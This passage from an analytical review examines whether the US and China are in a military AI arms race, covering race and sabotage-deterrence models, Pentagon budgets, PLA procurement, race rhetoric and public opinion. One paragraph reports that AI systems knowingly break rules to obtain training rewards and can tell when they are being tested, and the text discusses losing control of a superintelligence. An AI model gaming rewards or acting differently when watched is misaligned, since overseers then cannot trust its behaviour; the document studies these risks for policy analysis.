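Offensive AI is also hard to distinguish from defensive AI. A program that tracks an enemy's mobile launchers gives warning of an attack and also supplies the targets for attacking them. A perfect missile defence would protect a country's cities and let it attack others without fear of retaliation. Before 1914, Britain thought its fleet was purely defensive, while Germany saw it as a threat to its colonies and trade. Hardware gives some clues to its purpose, but the software inside gives almost none. A short-range interceptor fixed to the roof of a power station, for example, is plainly there to protect the station.

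### How teams trade safety for speed

The models described so far do not account for carelessness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competitors can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

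Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, where s is the safety level, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and then it has only added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. Each team takes more risk when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to have won anyway and so expects to lose less by cutting safety.

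Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas produce these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
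| Five teams, μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Knowing each other's capabilities is dangerous in this model because teams can tell when the race is close. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30 per cent of full precautions, and disaster is more likely than not.

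In the last two rows, however, going from two teams to five lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything can also be safer than teams that know only their own capability. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if teams know everything and 78 per cent if they know only their own capability. It is lowest, at 50 per cent, if they have no information.

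The teams would do better if they could all agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. In the five-team race with μ at 2, e at 1 and no information, that payoff is 0.08. It would be 0.2 if every team took full precautions.

These results assume a race with one prize, a disaster that ruins everyone and a gain in speed from carelessness. The first two assumptions mostly don't fit military software. No army permanently wins a race for target-ranking software, and a faulty program is likely to harm civilians or the army's own soldiers long before it harms the rival. *To regulate or not* (2019) is closer to the military case, since its careless developers move faster but bear the risk themselves. That gives an army a reason to test whether a program might fire on its own aircraft, but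 much less reason to test for harm to civilians, who have no say in the purchase. The third assumption holds, because an army that skips six months of testing has its software six months earlier. Officers who believe that a rival is just behind may find this attractive.

### Racing or pausing under uncertainty

Later authors have asked when a state would choose to stay out of a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between racing to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing, with no risk. The model sets the payoff of a safe win at 1. Its other quantities are the capability gap between the two states, how much of the prize the loser misses, the uncertainty about who can build superintelligence or whether anyone can, and the cost C of losing control of it.

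In a simplified version with two equal states, suppose the loser gets nothing, a state that races always beats one that pauses, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better once C is above about 2.3. If the rival races, the 15 per cent risk exists either way, and racing is better whatever C is. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 2.3 and a stag hunt when it is above. Assurance that the rival will pause thus becomes useful once a catastrophe is a little more than twice as bad as victory is good.

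In the full model, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, so if C is high enough, both states pause without trusting each other. If the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard, seeing a chance to catch up, races. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller and when states are less sure who would win. The second finding agrees with Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams are safest when they know least. Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium now, though they expect more room as leaders come to fear a loss of control.

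The weak point is the assumption that both states face the same 15 per cent risk and agree about C. In the simplified version, a government that thought the risk was 1 per cent would pause only if C were above 49. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar limit, because its two states learn about safety at the same fixed rate, which neither can raise by funding research. A model that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon published at RAND in 2025 allows for differing beliefs about costs and for returns on investment along the way. Those returns matter for military AI because an army gets useful software every year whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

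### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another way to keep states from racing. It argues that rival states can deter each other from trying to dominate through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a believable threat might lower the value of arming alone from 4 to 2. A state that expects its rival to show restraint would then prefer to do the same.

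For mutual sabotage to work, a state must be able to see that its rival is getting close, do enough damage to stop it, and be willing to try. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt all three. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and tests of it are often wrong. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. Bombing data centres would mean attacking the United States or China, both nuclear powers, over what looks like harmless computing. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described what would have to change for it to meet the conditions for deterrence.

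Rendall and colleagues accept that an attack is possible. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman think a state might hope to keep a limited strike from growing into a nuclear war. The threat of attack may therefore fail to stop a project at an early stage but still lead to war at a late one.

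Sabotage also requires the knowledge of a rival's progress that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. A state that watches its rival closely enough to know when to strike will also know when the race is close, and may cut its own precautions. Neither model includes both effects, so it is hard to say which would be larger. This comparison matters little for ordinary military software, because no government is likely to bomb a nuclear power's data centre to delay an improved drone.

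### Whether leading is safer than restraint

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of racing to superintelligence. The United States might lose the race. Racing might also start a war, because it would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, make the balance of power harder to judge and add to the tension over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Finally, the winner might lose control of the superintelligence it had built. They point out that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain rewards in training, and that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

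The best-known opposing argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety. A country two years ahead could use one year to make its systems safe, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since the leader in the model takes more precautions as its lead grows. But if a rival responds by trying harder, the lead will shrink and the leader will take fewer precautions.

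Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack while it was falling behind, and that the United States would then care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom they quote, worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, an official facing certain defeat by a careful rival would gain from a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of victory and a 15 per cent chance of disaster whenever e was above 0.15, so officials could take the gamble even if they thought defeat much less bad than disaster.

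The case for restraint also has a gap, because if China would race whatever the United States did, American restraint would make an American defeat more likely without removing the other two risks. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear to be racing, and that talk of a race could lead it to start. Their better answer is to work on safety and share the results, since no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety work would make sense whether or not China was racing, although a state might hesitate to share methods that also made its rival's AI more useful.

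Little of this applies to an army deciding whether to buy target-ranking software, because a lead in such software is temporary and losing control of it would not mean losing control of the world. The risk of war is still relevant, because it does not depend on superintelligence. If a government used present-day software for part of its nuclear warning system because it feared that its rival's was faster, it would have less time to discover that a warning of forty incoming missiles was false.

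## What spending and procurement data show

An arms race should show up in budgets, because states have to pay to arm against each other. Some scholars therefore define arms races by how fast military spending grows. Researchers can use these definitions to check whether the United States and China are racing in military AI, although the figures are much better for one country than for the other.

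### How fast spending grows in an arms race

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Two or more states must be raising their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Their foreign and defence policies must also be closely linked and their capabilities roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, which may reach 20 or 25. Other scholars draw the line elsewhere or give no number, but most look for growth well above normal.

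The 10 per cent threshold is only a rough guide. The four budgets on which Richardson tested his equations grew by just under 10 per cent a year between 1909 and 1913, so the continental build-up before the First World War would fall just short of it. A single year of fast growth is also weak evidence of an arms race, since a state may be replacing what it used up in a war. Wallace looked at total military spending, which would barely change if a state doubled a small AI programme.

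### Scharre's argument in 2021

Scharre argued that there was no AI arms race. In his view, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity rather than a weapon, and countries may well be racing to adopt it across their economies. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions about linked policies and comparable capabilities, but argued that they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the total.

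One weakness is that Scharre's figure of 0.7 per cent is a share, while Wallace's test concerns growth, and a race could start from a tiny base. The figure does show that AI was too small to drive up the whole budget, which is enough to rule out an arms race under Wallace's definition, but it does not show whether spending on AI itself was growing rapidly.

Scharre called the competition a security dilemma and worried about two results. One was that each side might automate more of its operations to keep up with the other's speed, until people could no longer control the fighting. High-frequency trading has helped to cause sudden market crashes in a similar way, but regulators can make exchanges halt trading automatically, and nobody can impose such a halt on two armies.

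Scharre's other worry was that armed forces would skimp on testing. Schedule pressure led the development programme for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Both dangers can arise without a large budget, so Scharre's warnings do not depend on the spending figures.

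### American budgets for 2026 and 2027

Congress funds the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, through annual appropriations. It has recently added one-time "mandatory" sums through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

According to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026), its total budget rose 17 per cent, from $861.9 billion in financial year 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026. The department requested $1,450 billion for 2027, which began in October 2026, a further increase of 44 per cent. Both increases are far above Wallace's threshold. But the annual appropriation grew by only 1 per cent in 2026, and nearly all the rest of that year's growth was one-time money.

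AI and drones depended on one-time money even more. The rows below overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| | 2026 | 2027 request | One-time part of the 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion (request) | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Defence against drones | $3.1 billion (request) | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Government-owned AI data centres | None | $46.0 billion | All |
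| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $0.2 billion | $54.6 billion | Most |

An official told DefenseScoop, in *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomy its own section. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion of the $13 billion for aircraft and $1.7 billion for surface vessels. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a small office that took over from Replicator, an earlier drone programme. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests that the group's proposed budget increase, from $225.9 million, may be the largest in one year for any defence office. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the group's money would have to come through reconciliation.

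The data centres are part of a $58.5 billion request for AI and for the networks that link commanders across the services. Most of the remaining $12.5 billion would go to adding AI to existing equipment and office work ($6.8 billion), the Maven Smart System and a related targeting network ($2.3 billion), and research ($2.2 billion).

Congress has not provided the one-time money. In July the House adopted a plan with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). After Democrats gained seats in those elections, McDougall judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option (*Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom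 America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

Senators have moved some of the requests into the annual budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, about a twentieth of what the Pentagon wanted for the group.

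The draft totals $1,072.7 billion. If it became law and no one-time money followed, the Pentagon's total would be roughly 6 per cent higher than in 2026 before inflation. Including military construction, which has its own bill, would make the increase slightly larger. That is close to what Wallace considered normal. McDougall also reports that the likely next chair of the House committee is talking about a $1 trillion cap, which could mean a small cut.

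### Chinese purchasing records

China publishes no comparable budget for military AI. The best public evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which collects procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) posts online.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. People still quote this estimate, but it predates the wide use of large language models.

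In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keyword searches and a language model to identify 2,857 contract award notices for AI-related purchases from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. This total does not show that spending has fallen since 2020, because it includes only published prices, whereas the older figure was an estimate of all PLA spending on AI.

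The count leaves out classified contracts, notices without a price and a batch missing from early 2023. It probably also misses some larger deals. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract may get follow-on work by private invitation, so the public record may contain a $200,000 trial but not the order that followed. On the other hand, their definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include virtual reality and some factory robots, which could inflate the count.

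They measured growth by comparing May to December 2023 with the same months of 2024. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. They report a 16 per cent rise in the number of notices, but their counts rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which is 20 per cent. Either figure is above Wallace's line, but this is one year's growth in a small and incomplete sample, and a few large contracts could have changed it.

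In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied an earlier stage of buying, when the PLA invites companies to bid. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites, which is fairly good evidence that the PLA is responding to its rival, as Wallace's definition requires. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

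Dividing the Pentagon's $58.5 billion by the $268 million a year in the Chinese notices gives a ratio of more than 200 to one, which is almost meaningless as a comparison of US and Chinese spending. The first figure is a request, mostly for data centres, that Congress has not granted. The second is the visible part of contracts the PLA has signed.

### Why the totals mislead

Even the American figures are hard to interpret, because AI is usually a component of something else. The $13.4 billion for autonomy in 2026 was spread over 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). An analysis found them by searching for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". A search like this includes a drone that a pilot steers by radio, with no AI on board, and misses a missile with image-recognition software if its paperwork uses other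 words.

Totals for the same programme also differ between documents, so accurate news reports can give different figures. The Pentagon's overview gives $46 billion for the data centres, which it describes as a multi-year investment. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a plan for $29.5 billion in more detailed papers, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports $4.2 billion in the procurement tables.

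Adding categories together is also risky. The Pentagon requested $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance. The two requests share $39.2 billion, so adding them to get $107.6 billion would count that money twice. The rest of Drone Dominance is for shooting drones down.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns little of Drone Dominance's funding to autonomy in a narrow sense. "Collaborative autonomy" gets $4.5 billion, compared with $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $13.5 billion for logistics under attack, and $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep. Another $2.4 billion, outside the programme, is for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the details are classified.

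Budgets are a poorer guide to military AI than to missiles. The same document requests $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the army, or about $4.3 million each, and a rival can estimate how many incoming missiles they might stop. A rival can't make a similar estimate from $2.2 billion of AI research. Because software costs so little to copy, an army's use of AI could also multiply while its spending stayed flat.

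People also often mistake technology firms' vast spending on data centres for evidence of an arms race. CEPA, a Washington research institute, observes that the leading AI companies are driven by profit and are not building weapons, and that there are enough statistics about the AI "race" to support any story. Scharre similarly argued in 2021 that adding private investment would make the total larger but even less a measure of arms.

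The Pentagon gives its staff commercial language models through a service called GenAI.mil, and it plans to rent commercial computing power to supplement its own. A country with many data centres can therefore expand its military AI quickly, much as a country with many car factories could once build tanks. But the Pentagon's budget already includes what it rents, so adding the cost of building data centres to military AI spending would count some of the same computing twice. It would also include a great deal of computing that serves civilian users.

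### Whether the argument survives the new figures

If Congress had approved the 2027 request, Scharre's claim that military AI spending was nowhere near the level of an arms race would be hard to defend. The request included $102.5 billion in one-time money for AI, drones and drone defence, which alone would have increased the whole 2026 military budget by 10 per cent.

Without the one-time money, the figures are much closer to what he described. The AI and command-network request falls to at most $12.5 billion, or about 1.1 per cent of the annual budget request. Growth from $5 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2027 would be about 14 per cent a year, but the comparison is unreliable because the older figure covers only research and development, while the newer one includes command networks. The request for autonomous and remotely operated systems falls to $14.8 billion, 10 per cent more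 than the 2026 request. Defense One's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025) noted that drone spending in 2026 also relied on one-time money, so even that increase may be misleading.

Spending has grown unevenly. According to Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026*, the Pentagon's research and development budget rose from $119.5 billion in 2022 to $140.9 billion in 2023, but was only $141.4 billion in 2025. The 2026 request was almost the same, plus $37.1 billion in one-time money if it was approved. An arms race of the kind Richardson modelled would produce steadier growth.

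It is also unclear whether the growth is mutual. The Chinese government announced increases of 7.2 per cent in its military budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, not adjusted for inflation. This is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. The official budget also omits some military spending. The CSET records are not enough to establish whether the growth is mutual, because nobody knows what fraction of Chinese purchases they contain.

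The American increase has mixed causes as well. The Pentagon's overview refers to winning "the AI arms race", which suggests rivalry. But the $350 billion package also contained about $36 billion for barracks, other facilities and school vouchers, and $47 billion for munitions, which the United States had used heavily in its war with Iran. Even the drone money may be as much a response to what officers have seen drones do in recent wars as to China's purchases.

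Scharre's conclusion still holds on Wallace's definition, but for a weaker reason than he gave. In 2021 the sums were too small to count as an arms race. The Pentagon has now asked for sums that would be large enough, so the case against calling it an arms race rests on Congress's refusal so far to fund the request and on the lack of evidence that China is doing the same. Congress could reverse its refusal quite quickly through a new reconciliation bill.

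### What armies buy and what they use

Money that Congress has approved may take years to become equipment that soldiers use, because officials must first commit it to contracts, companies must deliver, and units must train. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the one-time money from 2025 almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee also criticises the Pentagon for being slow to buy new technology and to use battlefield lessons in training. An office that had $226 million in 2026 would surely have struggled to spend $54.6 billion well in 2027, and the data centres would have to be built first.

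The gap between procurement and actual use may be wider in China. A request for proposals shows that a PLA office wants a product, and an award notice shows that a company has agreed to supply it. Neither shows that the product works or that a unit has adopted it. Small budgets and short deadlines suggest experiments, many of which presumably produce nothing the PLA uses.

But an army can adopt a lot of AI without buying much. GenAI.mil is open to the whole US defense department, and an officer there can start using a chatbot to sort intelligence reports within an afternoon. If a Chinese officer does the same with a free Chinese model, neither government's procurement records have to change.

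## What studies of race language and opinion show

Politicians and executives were describing AI as a race years before Scharre compared the claim with military budgets. The language may matter even if the budgets don't support the claim, because an official who believes there is a race may be less willing to wait for test results. Researchers have studied who uses race language and how often, but its effects are much harder to show.

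### Putin, a US commission and Trump

On 1 September 2017, at the start of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin gave a televised lesson in the Yaroslavl region. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) puts the expected audience at more than a million schoolchildren. Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

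Many people know only that sentence. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes the end of it and adds that the view has become commonplace in the world's capitals. But GantNews also reported that Putin next said it would be better if no single "pair of hands" gained a monopoly. If Russia led in AI, he said, it would share the technology with the rest of the world, as it does with nuclear technology. A country that is not in the lead gives up little by promising to share, but the whole passage is less of a call to race than the famous sentence alone.

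In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an awkward precedent because the Americans who started it feared a German bomb, and Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one.

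President Donald Trump made several such statements in 2026. In July he told the broadcaster CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 13 September a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for the day before. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

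In these statements, Putin and Trump were talking about AI as a general technology, and the commission about something close to superintelligence. None of the statements uses the words "arms race" or mentions a weapon an army might buy. Trump also did not say what the winner would gain or how anyone would know the race was over. The statements are therefore poor evidence of competition between armed forces, although writers on military AI often cite them for that purpose.

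### Counting race language in the press

A frame presents a subject in a way that draws attention to one part of it. For example, readers who see AI described as a race will probably ask who is ahead before they ask whether the software works.

CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles on AI, published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, for a "competition" frame. It counted any description of AI as a race between two or more actors, from "arms race" to "battle for talent". The number of articles with the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to call for change or criticised it. In the United States, those who most often used it to call for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the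 Department of Defense.

In a larger follow-up, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) compared the competition frame with three others. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources in the United States and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Only 2.6 per cent of those used any of the four frames.

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
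|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

In 2015, when campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons were especially active, the press used the "killer robots" frame almost as often as the competition frame. By 2020 it was the least common of the four frames, although diplomats working on military AI were still discussing little besides autonomous weapons.

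The competition figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the search was broad and picked up many press releases. Imbrie and colleagues counted an article if "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a word such as "battle", "rivalry" or "competition". Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 occurrences, or 30 per cent, and PR Newswire had more than any other source. Many of these releases presumably came from companies describing their markets, and an announcement of an AI competition for students might also have counted. The New York Times used the killer-robots frame slightly more often than the competition frame, by 121 to 105.

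Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign-policy publications may have passed the idea of a race to the general press after 2015. That is possible, but the counts show only which came first. They stop in 2020, before ChatGPT was released and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so they are weak evidence of how common the frame is now.

### How companies use the race with China

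*When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and two colleagues, examines how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. It is a history of who said what to whom, based on advertisements, testimony, company papers and policy documents, not a count over a fixed sample. Lu describes the work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

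The earliest examples are from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate after a scandal over users' data that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

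Some of the companies sell to armed forces. Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, was running Scale AI when he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022. Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

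OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. Lu found that the submission invoked China to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar language from Google, which wrote of a "global AI competition", and from Anthropic. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied themes in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and also found that industry witnesses often invoked competition and hostility between countries.

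These cases show that companies find the argument useful, but not that it is false, and Lu accepts that some of the people making it believe it. A history like this one is also drawn from occasions when someone mentioned China. To learn how much companies rely on the argument, a researcher would have to include the times they lobbied for the same things without it.

### Whether "arms race" is the right term

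In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. The paper is a five-page argument without data, so its warnings are best read as hypotheses.

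Talk alone could start a race in the stag hunt described earlier, where a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If its officials put that chance at 60 per cent but lower it to 40 after hearing repeated speeches about a race, arming becomes the better choice, even though the rival has done nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, because each state would arm anyway. Race language is therefore most dangerous where both sides would have preferred restraint, as they might with automated nuclear warning.

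Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, objected to the term "arms race" in her essay *The frame problem*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), which published it, summarised her view as that the arms-race frame is inaccurate and potentially dangerous. In its own introduction, the Bulletin adds that AI is many technologies, and that many and probably most of their uses are not military. This is a good reason not to call the whole competition over AI an arms race. It is a much weaker objection to using the term for two armies that buy attack drones in response to each other, since warships also combined many technologies with civilian uses.

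*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024) reviews the literature on a related comparison, between US-China competition in AI and the Cold War. It attributes the comparison largely to “securitisation”, in which officials and commentators come to treat a subject as a matter of national security. Another objection is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that people in the West are almost the only ones promoting the strong version of the race narrative, and that American companies are mainly racing each other.

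Some critics of AI race language still think a military race exists. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that fear of an all-powerful machine feeds competition between nations and helps technology firms, but also states that an "actual arms race" in AI-powered military technology is under way. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, some involving armed groups, rather than a single contest between the United States and China. This describes military purchases better, because the rival that most worries an army is often a neighbor.

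The term can also draw attention to things that a study of one weapon at a time would miss. A rule about testing can forbid a navy from putting a target-ranking program into service after six months of tests instead of twelve. But someone looking only at the rule wouldn't learn why the navy was in a hurry, or that its rival may now cut its own tests to three months. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses keep escalating, and warns that China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Richardson's equations describe the same kind of reaction, but with weapons instead of trade restrictions.

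People can think in terms of an arms race without wanting to win one. Rendall and colleagues use the idea to argue for restraint. They draw on earlier arms races for two of their three risks, defeat and war, and for their example of the United States telling the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. Someone who insisted that AI was only a general technology, like electricity, would have less reason to look at that history. The term seems worth keeping when two armed forces are visibly responding to each other, as long as whoever uses it says which forces and what they are buying.

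### Public opinion in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on an online survey of 9,000 people that the polling company Ipsos conducted in January 2026. The sample included 1,000 people each from the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Spain, Italy, Germany, France and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

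Three of the uses were not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country people preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the autonomous defence system lowest, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

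The public therefore appears to draw the same line as the diplomats in Geneva, and to be fairly relaxed about target lists, which fall on the other side of it. The survey's wording may partly explain this. The item on target lists reads "AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes", with no mention of mistakes, civilians or how long an officer spends on each target. People who had just read about a bombed milk lorry might have given it a lower score.

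Jungherr and colleagues then looked for attitudes associated with overall support for the six uses. Belief in the benefits of AI had the strongest association, with each extra point on that scale linked to 0.45 points more support. The figure for willingness to use military force was 0.17. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with overall support, though it was linked to lower support for the autonomous defence system. Campaigners against killer robots therefore can't assume that their supporters will also oppose other military AI.

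People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that some respondents may be reasoning as in a security dilemma, in which AI is dangerous, but other countries are building it, so their own army needs it too. Or these respondents may think AI is important, in both good and bad ways. Confidence in the international order also went with higher support, again contrary to the prediction. It is also possible that some people give high scores to most questions, which could explain both results.

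Trust in China to behave responsibly had no clear relationship with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. This counts against the idea that rivalry with China explains public support. Distrust of Russia was associated with higher support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. But a person can distrust China without thinking it is ahead in AI, and Jungherr and colleagues describe no question that mentions an AI race.

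A survey experiment could test whether mentioning an arms race changes people's opinions. Researchers would randomly assign half the respondents to read a description of a new targeting program and the other half to read the same description with a sentence about an arms race, then compare how much testing each group wanted. Without random assignment, a survey can show which opinions are correlated but not whether the word "race" changes any of them.

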